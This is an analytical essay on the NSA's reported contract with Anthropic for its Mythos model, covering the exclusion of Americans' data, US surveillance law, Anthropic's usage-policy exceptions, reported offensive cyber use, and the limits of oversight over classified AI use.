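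Senator Mark Warner said in June that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The US official who spoke to The Economist's editor said that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an exercise to test the security of internal networks. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an official who likewise said that the model had found vulnerabilities in an authorised test and that no outsider had broken in. It remains unclear how many systems Mythos got into, but by either account it found weaknesses in systems that the government tries very hard to protect.

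Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and patch vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's own systems. The agency was also testing the model against foreign networks, and a recently departed senior official said that shutting it off would have been "unilateral disarmament". People who want to keep a tool have an incentive to exaggerate its value, but other decisions suggest that the government did value Mythos highly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, citing the Financial Times, says that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to adapt the model and support its use. After that much work, the NSA can't replace Mythos just by installing another model.

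The White House also rejected Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos access to about 70 more companies, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Officials were concerned about security. They also believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, and presumably did not want government users to compete for it with dozens of new customers.

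### Did the NSA give way, or give nothing up?

The NSA may have accepted Anthropic's terms because it needed Mythos and had no comparable model it could run on its classified networks. Anthropic had just lost its Pentagon business over the same limits, so nobody could assume it was bluffing when it insisted on them again. The officials linked Wiles's authorisation to the chip shortage.

The officials gave a different reason for the terms of the contract. They said existing law already restricts what the agencies may do with Americans' information, so accepting the exclusion meant giving up little. This claim deserves some suspicion, because officials who have given way to a company that their own government calls a security risk have good reason to say they gave up nothing.

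Even so, need explains the NSA's choice of Anthropic better than it explains the contract's terms. The Pentagon needed Anthropic too. In February, Claude was the only frontier model in its classified work, and the chip shortage affected both the Pentagon and the spy agencies. Hegseth still broke off relations over two exceptions, so dependence on a supplier was evidently not enough to make him concede.

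The comparison is imperfect because circumstances had changed by May. Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos when Hegseth set his deadline. An official who had recently left the administration said that "panic set in" once the department found it had barred itself from using the model. Wiles, rather than Hegseth, decided to let the NSA keep it, and she had not spent months arguing with Amodei over who controls the military's software. Hegseth might have given way if Mythos had appeared in January, or Wiles might have accepted the exclusion even for an ordinary model.

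The best evidence for the officials' account is that the White House wanted to use the contract as a model for other companies. A buyer pressured into a painful concession usually tries to keep it exceptional so that other suppliers don't ask for the same. If the White House was content to offer the same terms to companies that had not yet asked for them, it probably did not find them very restrictive. A less flattering explanation is that the intelligence agencies also needed OpenAI's models. Officials hoped that Anthropic's contract would lead to one with OpenAI, which had published its own red line against mass domestic surveillance. A template that already included that limit might have been the quickest way to get a second supplier.

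The officials' reason also explains why an agency could accept an exclusion for Americans' data, but not why it would give up a clause that removes every other supplier limit, on subjects that surveillance law doesn't cover. Either the NSA saw no other Anthropic rule that would interfere with its work, perhaps because the company had already written exceptions for intelligence work, or it saw some and accepted them to keep Mythos, which would mean that need did shape the terms.

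### What should happen when the chips arrive

The explanations lead to different expectations once the NSA can choose among several frontier models. If it accepted the exclusion only because it lacked alternatives, it should try to drop the term at renewal or give more of its work to suppliers that offer "any lawful use". If it gives up almost nothing by accepting the exclusion, the term should survive and appear in contracts with other companies. If it mainly wanted Mythos for its skill at finding flaws, new chips by themselves should change little. The NSA would stay with Anthropic, and its bargaining position would not improve, until a rival model could do the same work.

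The Pentagon had already begun to widen its choice of AI suppliers. On 1 May, it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to deploy their technology on its classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). The agreements cover networks that handle top secret material, though it was unclear at the time how many of the companies had permission to operate on them. Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

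Two announcements also pointed to more computing capacity for the spy agencies, but neither shows that the shortage had ended. In June, Amazon offered the agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). A month later, the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos announced plans to run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside data centres accredited for highly classified work (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). Credits make computing cheaper but don't add chips, and the CoreWeave project was still only a plan.

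By August, Pentagon officials said that close to 100 percent of the military systems that had used Claude for classified work had switched to other frontier models. One official said the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. The NSA was still using Mythos. This suggests the chip shortage doesn't fully explain the agency's reliance on Anthropic, since other parts of the department had found models they could run. It fits better with the view that the NSA wanted something only Mythos could then do well.

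The evidence has gaps. The Pentagon officials had reason to make the switch sound easy, because they were defending their decision to expel Anthropic. The models that replaced Claude may have been older or smaller ones that could run on existing chips. The NSA's networks also differ from the rest of the Pentagon's, and a model available on one set may not be available on the other.

A contract that the NSA negotiated while it had several suitable models to choose from would be much better evidence, but no such contract is publicly known. An agreement with OpenAI would help, but if it excluded surveillance of Americans, that might only reflect what OpenAI had asked for. The most informative case would be a contract with a supplier that asked for no limits. If the NSA still included the exclusion for Americans' data, the bargaining explanation would be hard to defend.

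## Whether surveillance law explains the difference

The officials' claim that the NSA gave up little rests on two rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported them: the NSA and the CIA may not gather intelligence in the United States, and they face significant restrictions on how they gather information on Americans overseas. White House officials also saw no need for an "any lawful use" clause at the intelligence agencies.

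Surveillance law can explain why the Pentagon accepts fewer limits from suppliers only if three things are true. The law must already stop the NSA from spying on Americans. The exclusion for Americans' data must forbid roughly what the law forbids, or the NSA would give something up by accepting it. And the law must restrict the NSA more than the rest of the Pentagon, because otherwise Hegseth could have accepted Anthropic's limit on surveillance with as little loss.

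### What the law stops the NSA from doing

The NSA collects some communications inside the United States, contrary to the newspaper's shorthand. Under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the government makes American phone, email and cloud companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. If a foreign general uses an American email service, the NSA can get his messages from the company's servers in the United States. The Congressional Research Service calls this "domestic electronic surveillance" in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on this surveillance, according to McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026).

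FISA mainly restricts whom the NSA may target. According to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), a section 702 target must be a foreigner who reasonably appears to be outside the United States and is likely to have or receive foreign intelligence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the categories of intelligence and the procedures once a year, and analysts then choose individual targets without returning to the court. The government had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before.

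Targeting an American is much harder. The government generally has to show the court probable cause to believe that the person is a foreign power or works for one. In 2025, the government as a whole targeted about 606 people and groups under probable-cause orders, and 49 of them were US persons.

The court sometimes refuses government requests. In 2024, Congress added international drug trafficking to the subjects that count as foreign intelligence, and the government asked to use section 702 for it. In February 2025, the court refused the request because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not spell out the stricter standard for information about Americans, which must be necessary to a foreign intelligence purpose, not just related to one. The agencies rewrote the procedures, and the court approved them in April.

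Executive Order 12333 governs most of the collection that FISA doesn't, much of it abroad. It lets the intelligence agencies collect information about US persons only in certain categories and under procedures the Attorney General has approved. It bars the CIA from electronic surveillance inside the United States, with narrow exceptions such as training and testing. But it allows agencies other than the FBI to collect significant foreign intelligence inside the country, as long as they aren't doing it to learn about Americans' domestic activities.

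Stated accurately, the officials' claim is therefore that the NSA may collect intelligence inside the United States but normally may not target Americans with that collection. This is still a serious restriction, and it is enough to support the first step of their argument.

Surveillance law was a safer explanation for the difference in May than it is now, because Section 702 has since lapsed. The law has always had an expiry date. Congress moved the latest one from 30 April to 12 June (U.S. Congress, 2026), then let it pass without a renewal. The NSA can keep collecting under existing court orders until they run out on 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). In mid-November, Congress had still not settled whether to restore the law through the annual defense bill, or whether to require a warrant for searches of Americans'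 data (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). If Congress doesn't renew the law, the government will generally need a separate court order for each foreign target once the existing orders run out.

The lapse may also have weakened the protection for Americans abroad. Section 702 expired along with the rest of FISA's Title VII, including section 704, which required a court order before the government could target an American overseas with collection outside the country. The Congressional Research Service discusses only section 702, but the lapse seems to mean that no statute now requires a court order for new surveillance of that kind. Executive Order 12333 still provides a real check by requiring the Attorney General to find probable cause in each case. However, the Attorney General works for the president, who can change the executive order unilaterally.

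A contract term stays the same when the law changes. An exclusion that added almost nothing to the law in May could therefore add a good deal by next spring if Congress does nothing. It could also add more if Congress widens the government's powers, as it did in 2024. Goitein (2026), a critic of section 702 at the Brennan Center for Justice, testified to the Senate that the 2024 act let the government compel help from a "dizzying range" of American companies and organisations.

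### What the law lets the NSA do with Americans' data

An agency can follow every targeting rule and still hold much information about Americans. If the exclusion also covers that information, the NSA gave up more than the officials suggested.

**Incidental collection.** Surveillance of a foreign target also collects the messages he exchanges with Americans. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, defends section 702 partly by arguing that it captures Americans' information only in this way. In a fact sheet, he adds that strict rules govern what happens to that information. But with about 350,000 targets, the program can still collect messages from many Americans.

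He is referring to minimisation procedures, the rules that limit how an agency may use, keep and share what it collects. When the NSA sends a report to other agencies, it normally replaces an American's name with a phrase such as "a U.S. person". A reader who needs the name can ask for it. The NSA revealed 24,487 identities on request in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers trying to break into critical infrastructure. US persons also include companies, so many of the identities may not have belonged to individuals.

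NSA analysts can see Americans' messages despite minimisation. The agency also holds "unminimized" material, which nobody has yet assessed for foreign intelligence. A frontier model could help most with this material. Officials told the New York Times that AI is particularly valuable for finding intercepts that analysts have overlooked, and an overlooked message is often one that nobody has sorted yet. A strict exclusion would cause the most difficulty for this work.

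Analysts can also search section 702 data for a particular American, using a name, phone number or email address. They need a reason to think the search will return foreign intelligence, but they don't need a warrant. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used 7,724 search terms associated with US persons in 2025, slightly fewer than the year before. The FBI reported 7,413 searches, compared with 119,383 in 2022, according to the government's fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. The first total counts search terms and the second counts searches, so they can't be added together. Goitein argues that the FBI's number may be far too low because the bureau failed to track all its searches.

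Supporters of these searches say no warrant is needed. *Section 702*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that the government may read information it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI may look at a suspect's tax returns without a warrant. It also says the surveillance court has ruled four times that an FBI search of the data is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. This may be right as constitutional law, but it does not help the officials' argument. If these searches are lawful, an exclusion that forbids the NSA to run them with Anthropic's model takes away something the agency could otherwise do.

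AI also makes it harder to define a search for an American. The procedures are built around search terms. Suppose an analyst gives a model several thousand messages and asks who has been helping a foreign official get around sanctions. The model might name an American even though nobody typed an American's name. The published rules don't make clear whether the statistics would count this as a search for an American. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in March, would address part of the problem by including automated searches in its definition and applying its warrant rule whenever retrieving information about Americans is a significant purpose, whatever words the analyst uses. In the sanctions example, the government could still argue that finding an American was not a significant purpose.

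**Collection abroad.** Section 702 accounts for only part of what the NSA collects. Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), supported Anthropic in court. Their brief, attached to the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), points out that Americans' data often passes through or is stored in other countries, where the NSA collects in bulk under Executive Order 12333. The brief cites a 2013 report that the agency was gathering nearly five billion phone location records a day, including Americans'. That figure is old and comes from the documents leaked by Edward Snowden, so it is a poor guide to the volume today, but the legal point doesn't depend on the volume. Neither Himes's assurance nor the statistics on section 702 cover collection under the order.

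The largest gap is in data the government buys from brokers, who gather it from phone apps, websites and credit bureaus. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) has acknowledged buying location data from smartphones in the United States. It kept the American records in a separate database, which its staff could search with internal approval. The NSA has bought access to "netflow" records, which list the computers that have been in contact and can reveal what people look at online.

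No statute clearly forbids these purchases. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what the government can demand from communications companies, but brokers aren't communications companies. The Pentagon says that FISA doesn't apply to purchases either. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week of a suspect's phone location records. But the government had demanded those records from a phone company, and the DIA considers the decision a narrow one that doesn't address buying data.

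The Pentagon's manual on intelligence activities, DoDM 5240.01, makes buying easier still. It lets the department's intelligence organisations deliberately collect "publicly available" information about US persons if they reasonably believe they need it for an authorised function. Its definition of "publicly available" includes anything the public can get by subscription or purchase. A record of someone's visits to a clinic can therefore count as publicly available under the manual because a broker sells it.

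In a further policy in 2024, ODNI told agencies to limit their collection of sensitive personal data as far as is feasible and consistent with their missions. ACLU and CDT call this weak, and they seem right, since each agency judges what its own mission requires. Nazzaro reports in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* that the House passed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have required the government to get a warrant before buying such data, but that the Senate never took it up.

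If the exclusion applies to purchased records, the NSA made a real concession. The Pentagon had reportedly fought to delete a clause on the same subject during its talks with Anthropic.

### Three readings of the exclusion

How much the exclusion restricts the NSA depends on whether the classified wording forbids targeting Americans, using data the NSA knows is theirs, or using data that might be theirs. An example with invented figures shows how much these restrictions differ.

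Suppose the NSA wants to run 1,000,000 intercepted messages through a model, and 2 percent of them, or 20,000, involve a US person. A filter first checks phone numbers, addresses and names, and removes 95 percent of those 20,000 messages. The other 1,000 reach the model.

| Reading of the exclusion | What has to stay out of the model | Do the 1,000 missed messages break the contract? |
|---|---|---|
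| No targeting of Americans | No category of message, only requests aimed at Americans | No |
| No data known to be Americans' | The 19,000 messages that the filter caught | Not until someone recognises them |
| No data that might be Americans' | Every message that could involve an American | Yes, all 1,000 |

If the exclusion only forbids targeting, the NSA doesn't need the filter. It could give the model all 20,000 messages, as long as nobody asked the model to report on one of the Americans. This limit is close to the existing rules on collection, and the agency would lose little besides using the model to search for information about particular Americans.

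But "targeting" is ambiguous. If an analyst asks a model to flag unusual behaviour in a purchased database of several million people, he could be said to have targeted all of them or none. The NSA has read surveillance terms very broadly before. For nearly a decade, it collected the records of virtually every phone call in the United States under a law that covered only records "relevant" to an investigation. It reasoned that all the records were relevant because some might turn out to be useful.

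A ban on data known to be Americans' gives more protection, because the NSA has to remove any it finds. The agency doesn't break the contract when it gives the model the 1,000 missed messages. But if the model's summary shows that one of the writers votes in Ohio, the agency then knows the writer is American, and presumably has to remove the message and perhaps redo the summary.

This reading gives the NSA an incentive not to check carefully. If the filter caught only half the Americans' messages, 10,000 would reach the model instead of 1,000, and the NSA still wouldn't have broken the rule. A supplier that wanted the term to limit the NSA in practice would have to ask for a minimum standard of checking. Americans living abroad would be at particular risk, because the Pentagon's manual presumes that someone outside the United States is not a US person unless there is specific information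 to the contrary, and a foreign phone number provides none.

The strictest reading bans anything that might be an American's, which is probably unworkable for intercepted messages. After filtering, 981,000 messages remain, and roughly one in every 981 involves an American, but nobody knows which ones. The filter would have to catch more than 99.995 percent of the messages involving Americans to bring the expected number missed below one.

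The NSA could make the filter stricter, but it would then throw away foreign messages as well. If the filter wrongly flagged 5 percent of the 980,000 messages that involve no Americans, the agency would lose 49,000 of them, more than twice the number of Americans' messages it removed. One of those might be the message the analyst was looking for. And if the NSA used Anthropic's model to identify the Americans, it would be using the model on their data before filtering it out.

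The real share of Americans' messages could be well above or below 2 percent. None of the official figures above measures it. Counts of targets and searches don't show how many people the targets write to or how much data there is to search. The House bill calls for the government to publish estimates of this kind.

The officials' claim that the exclusion barely limits the NSA is convincing only if it forbids only targeting Americans. Some evidence supports that reading. ACLU and CDT cite reporting that Anthropic did not object to the use of its models on information collected under FISA, which can include Americans' messages to foreign targets. That reporting was about the Pentagon talks, and Anthropic could have asked the NSA for stricter limits. Still, it would be surprising if Anthropic did not object to the use of this material in February but insisted in May that the NSA, whose main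 business is intercepted communications, exclude all of it. If the exclusion covers only targeting, it barely limits the NSA mainly because it protects Americans less than the phrase "not used on Americans' data" suggests.

### The Pentagon works under much of the same law

Even on the narrow reading, surveillance law doesn't explain why the Pentagon refused. FISA binds the whole government. Executive Order 12333 applies to the NSA, the DIA, and the armed services' intelligence units, and they all follow the same departmental manual. The NSA has additional rules for signals intelligence, but the other units also face limits on spying on Americans.

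Pentagon officials said much the same. The department's spokesman called mass surveillance of Americans illegal. According to Nazzaro, Emil Michael told the publication Pirate Wires that the Pentagon is "not the FBI" or the Department of Homeland Security, and that portraying it as wanting domestic surveillance was "crazy". Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also thought it unlikely that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in US law.

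If the law means that the NSA gives up little by accepting a ban on surveillance, the same should have been true of the Pentagon. The Pentagon arguably had less to lose, since most of the surveillance that has become public, Nazzaro notes, involved agencies such as the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security rather than the wider military. If the officials' reasoning were right, we would expect the military to accept a ban first and the NSA to resist.

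A better legal explanation would consider how each organisation handles data as well as what it may collect. The NSA already has to check whether a section 702 target is foreign, record search terms associated with Americans and hide Americans' names in its reports, and it has trained staff and software for this. A supply command or a military hospital has no such staff or software, and most of the people in its files are Americans. Under either of the stricter readings, an exclusion for Americans' data would stop the Pentagon from using a model on its own soldiers' records.

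That would be a good reason to refuse a department-wide exclusion based on data, but Anthropic hadn't asked the Pentagon for one. It wanted to forbid mass surveillance, which a hospital isn't doing when it uses a model to schedule appointments. The practical argument therefore explains why the NSA's term wouldn't suit the Pentagon as a whole, but not why Hegseth rejected the narrower limit he was offered.

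### The difference in mission

The organisations' work explains the difference better than surveillance law does. Anthropic's other limit was on lethal autonomous weapons. The NSA fires no weapons, so it could accept such a ban, if its contract contains one, with almost no effect on its work. The same ban would affect the Pentagon's missile defense, its drones and the wars it expects to fight. The Pentagon would have had reason to resist Anthropic's terms even if the two had agreed completely about surveillance.

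The NSA's and the Pentagon's different missions also help to explain the missing clause. Most of the NSA's work is either intercepting and analysing foreign communications or attacking and defending computer networks. Its lawyers can go through a supplier's usage policy and ask for exceptions where the policy would restrict that work. The Pentagon wanted one set of terms for millions of staff, from payroll clerks to missile crews. No one could list all their legitimate uses in advance, so a clause allowing all lawful uses saves a great deal of negotiation.

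This argument works better for the NSA than for "the intelligence agencies" as a whole. The CIA has carried out drone strikes, so a limit on autonomous weapons could matter to it, but the officials spoke as if the two agencies were in the same position.

The DIA is an intelligence agency, follows the same manual as the NSA, and doesn't run missile batteries. If mission decided the terms, the DIA should also be able to do without an "any lawful use" clause, but Hegseth's January order made no exception for it or any other intelligence agency in his department. The NSA got different terms after the White House stepped in to let it keep a model it badly wanted, and nobody has reported a similar intervention for the DIA.

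## What intelligence agencies may still do with the models

An agency can promise not to use a model on Americans' data and still use it very freely on everyone else's, and most of the NSA's work concerns foreigners. Since 2024, intelligence agencies have had looser rules than Anthropic's ordinary customers, in that they are allowed a wider range of uses.

### Exceptions for foreign intelligence

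In 2024, Anthropic put Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet on the Amazon marketplace that serves the intelligence community. Its ordinary usage policy would have ruled out much of what the agencies do, so the company wrote exceptions for a few selected government bodies. According to Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, these bodies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. The company gave examples few people would object to, such as combating human trafficking, exposing covert sabotage campaigns, and spotting military preparations early enough for diplomats to act. But the permission was much wider than these examples and would also cover reading a friendly government's messages before trade talks.

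Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, the design or use of weapons, and malicious cyber operations. It also limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, one of the lower levels on its scale of how dangerous a model could be.

Anthropic's help page, *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, still described much the same arrangement in December 2025 and listed domestic surveillance among the uses that remained prohibited. The page says that before making an exception, Anthropic considers whether the model suits the task, what legal powers the agency has, whether the agency will keep talking to Anthropic, what safeguards it has against misuse and mistakes, and how much independent and democratic oversight it is under. In effect, Anthropic was relying partly on the government's own overseers to catch misuse it could not see itself. Under these criteria, weaker oversight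 would be a reason to grant fewer exceptions.

Anthropic's general *Usage Policy*, as in force in late November 2026, allows the company to sign government contracts that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the contract and the safeguards adequate. The policy doesn't list the agencies or what they may do.

Some suppliers may not need an exception. OpenAI's usage policy restricted the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", and Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* points out that this may not rule out legal monitoring.

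Anthropic's private terms allowed more than its published exception. Judge Lin found that by January 2026 the terms for Pentagon work also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The table shows how the different terms apply to four tasks.

| Task | Public usage policy | Published exception, December 2025 | Terms for Pentagon work, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for flaws in the agency's own network | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
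| Summarise a foreign official's intercepted messages | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| Break into a foreign government's network | Barred | Barred | Allowed |
| Carry out mass surveillance of Americans | Barred | Barred | Barred |

Anyone who had read only Anthropic's website in December 2025 would have got the third task wrong.

### The reported cyber work

The Financial Times's June 2026 report on Anthropic engineers working at the NSA concerned this third task. Its sources expected Mythos to be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. They did not know whether the engineers were helping with any live operation. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) says the agency first tried the model on its own systems,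 then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and then began to explore offensive uses.

An NSA spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny the story, and Anthropic did not respond to questions, according to TechCrunch's *NSA said to be readying Anthropic’s Mythos for use in cyber operations*.

In August, officials went somewhat further and said the NSA was using Mythos to look for potential weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. None of these reports, however, describes a break-in using Mythos.

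Anthropic's public policy clearly forbids such work. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) added a section on attacking computers and networks, which took effect that September. Users may not look for or exploit flaws in a system, or build tools to intercept communications, without the owner's authorisation. The president can authorise the NSA to enter a Chinese ministry's network, but that doesn't satisfy the policy, because the permission has to come from the ministry. The exceptions of 2024 left a little more room, because they kept only the ban on "malicious" cyber operations, and a government lawyer could argue that lawful espionage isn't malicious, an argument that doesn't get around the need for the owner's permission.

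If the NSA has Anthropic's permission, it must therefore come from terms that aren't public. The NSA may have been relying on the contract that officials described in May, or on the January terms for Pentagon work, though the Pentagon had since broken with Anthropic. The early-access programme, Project Glasswing, is a poor fit because, as Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* notes, Anthropic was offering Mythos to selected institutions to help them build defences. The published exception doesn't fit either, because it excludes this kind of work and a model that Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release would be unlikely to count as Level 2.

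Even a carefully written contract would have trouble separating defence from offence. Suppose Mythos finds a flaw in a program that both the Pentagon and a foreign army use. The NSA can tell the maker, who will fix it for everyone, or keep quiet and use the flaw to get into the foreign army's computers. The government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies argue for disclosure or secrecy and the AI company has no part. Even the public policy would allow the search itself, as long as the NSA tested a copy of the program on its own machines. A supplier that wanted to stay out of offensive work would have to control what happens to the flaws afterwards, for instance by requiring the agency to disclose them. Anthropic's published terms contain no such requirement.

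CPO Magazine's *Inside Source Claims Anthropic Has Sent Mythos AI Engineers to NSA* reports that critics objected to Anthropic even appearing to take part in US cyber operations after its stand against the Pentagon. The charge of hypocrisy is weak, because neither of the two limits Anthropic had fought for covered hacking foreign governments, and in February Amodei had openly listed cyber operations among national security agencies' uses of Claude. A fairer complaint is that the public usage policy, read alone, is misleading about how the government uses the company's technology.

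### People outside the United States

In February 2026, Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* noted that Anthropic's ordinary usage policy banned tracking any person, not only US citizens. The current version is just as broad and also covers tracking someone through data that others have already collected. An ordinary customer therefore can't use Claude to track a shopkeeper in Lyon through his messages and movements. In the Pentagon talks, however, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions, and the surveillance limit it kept protected only Americans. If the NSA's contract has the same limit, the shopkeeper has only the protection that US law and policy give him.

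Michael told reporters in February that the country already had "a robust set of laws about surveillance", but most of those laws protect people in the United States and Americans abroad. The main rule for foreigners is Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in 2022. It requires agencies to take everyone's privacy into account, whatever their nationality, and to collect signals intelligence only as far as necessary and proportionate for listed purposes. A president can revoke the order without Congress's approval.

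There is a good case for treating Americans differently from foreigners. A government can arrest and prosecute its own citizens, and it depends on their votes. If it can watch all of them, it can find its critics and the journalists they talk to, and perhaps frighten them into silence. The NSA can do much less damage to French democracy by reading French messages. Amodei raised this kind of objection when he wrote that in a few cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values".

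Governments need foreign intelligence to find out what hostile armies are planning, and the people who know won't consent to being watched. An agency that needed an American-style court order for every foreigner it watched would miss a great deal, while its rivals carried on as before.

One argument against the distinction between Americans and foreigners is that a foreigner under surveillance abroad can't vote in American elections, will rarely be able to sue and will probably never know he was watched. He may also face worse consequences from a mistake. As Biddle recalls, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Anthropic's model in its bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". If a model wrongly links a man in Iran to a terrorist group, the mistake could lead to an air strike, whereas an American in Ohio would probably face an investigation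 and, at worst, a trial.

Amodei's warning about profiles of people assembled from scattered records also applies regardless of nationality, because such a profile is just as intrusive for someone living abroad.

A limit that protects only Americans may not fully protect them, because allied agencies may also have access to the models. The NSA's British counterparts have said that they have access to Mythos through Britain's AI Security Institute, Axios reported. If each country's contract protected only its own people, each ally could study the other's citizens and share what it found. Executive Order 12333 forbids US agencies to ask anyone else to do what the order forbids them to do, but that doesn't clearly cover information an ally offers without being asked.

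The distinction seems right for foreign officials, soldiers and weapons programmes, but is much harder to defend for whole populations. The need for intelligence can justify reading a general's messages, but it doesn't by itself justify profiling everyone with a phone in his capital. A supplier could allow the first and forbid the second, wherever the people live. The agencies would object that they often find unknown spies or terrorists by starting from a large set of data about ordinary people. Limiting that method would be a real drawback, and the NSA would have been much less willing to accept such a rule than the one it was reportedly ready to accept.

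### How a breach would come to light

Suppose an NSA team runs Anthropic's model on Americans' messages that the contract excludes. If the agency obtained the messages lawfully and its own rules allow analysts to search them, the team has broken only the contract.

The NSA's inspector general could find out, since the office has access to classified work. But inspectors general mainly look for illegality, waste and abuse, and the NSA's would have to decide that a promise to a supplier was worth investigating. They also depend on the president to keep their jobs, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

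By law, the agencies must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. But an agency might not think to report a lawful search that broke a contract, and if it did report one, the members could say little about it in public. For example, when an unnamed official contradicted Senator Warner's remark about Mythos, nobody outside the classified briefings could tell who was right.

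The Justice Department reports breaches of court-approved procedures to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Those procedures don't cover an exclusion in a contract with an AI company unless the government writes it into them. The court also has no general role in approving NSA hacking of foreign governments' networks.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was set up to examine such questions from outside the agencies. It can see classified information but publishes much of what it finds. Judges and members of the intelligence committees knew for years that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, but the public learned of it only from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. In 2014 the board concluded that the programme had no sound legal basis.

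In January 2025, however, President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving only one, too few to vote on a report or open a new investigation. Before the board can do either again, the president, whose agencies it would examine, must nominate new members. Even a full board might have no say over a model that the NSA uses against Chinese networks, because its mandate is counterterrorism.

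Anthropic can do a lot to enforce its rules in its commercial business. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes how the company found and stopped customers who were using Claude for hacking and surveillance, among other things. Anthropic can't use technical monitoring to do this on a classified network, where it doesn't see the prompts. According to Biddle, when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in an air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he replied that he did not know.

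The engineers at the NSA might see more. If the reports are right, they are adapting the model for particular jobs, so they must know roughly what some of those jobs are. But the security specialist Jacob Krell told CPO Magazine that offensive cyber programmes are among the government's most tightly compartmented activities. Even people with clearances see only the parts they need. An engineer who noticed a breach could presumably tell only colleagues cleared for the same programme. If Anthropic's chief executive weren't cleared for it, the company might be unable to act on what its engineer knew.

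**The wider Pentagon** has some different overseers. The armed services committees do most of the oversight in Congress, and the Secretary of Defense has to notify them within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. Which committees hear about a use of Mythos may therefore depend on its purpose, since espionage goes to the intelligence committees and a military attack to the armed services committees. The phrase "offensive cyber operations" in the June reports could mean either.

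A supply command has neither the NSA's trained staff nor a court that reviews its procedures, so it might misuse purchased data without anyone noticing. But much more of the Pentagon's business is unclassified, and outsiders have a better chance of obtaining its contracts. The Intercept obtained its 400 pages by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. That would be harder with the NSA, because a 1959 law lets the agency withhold almost anything about its activities.

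Even the Pentagon's released papers don't show the oversight terms, which matter most here. Biddle reports that the government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of the amended OpenAI contract of 27 February. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks, which may include one. The OpenAI contract also provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands. Like the engineers at the NSA, they could give their employer some view of how its model is used, though it isn't clear whether watching for misuse is part of their job.

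### Why the stricter term may be harder to check

In February, before the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) quoted a source on the problem of ensuring that the military keeps to agreed terms, or even to the law. The source said "the whole game" is to build systems that make the deployment safe and to have oversight "on the back end".

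One advantage of an "any lawful use" clause is that checking compliance doesn't require anyone to take on a new task. Inspectors general, congressional committees and the surveillance court already review whether uses are lawful, which is all the clause requires. They may do this badly, or accept the government's answer too readily, as some did with the phone records.

If the NSA's reported exclusion goes beyond the law, someone has to take on the new task of comparing what the analysts did with the contract's definition of Americans' data. Anthropic cares most about the result but can't see the analysts' work. The overseers can, but the exclusion isn't a law they are responsible for enforcing. Outsiders might otherwise put pressure on both, but they don't know the definition, so they couldn't recognise a breach even if someone leaked a full account of what the analysts had done.

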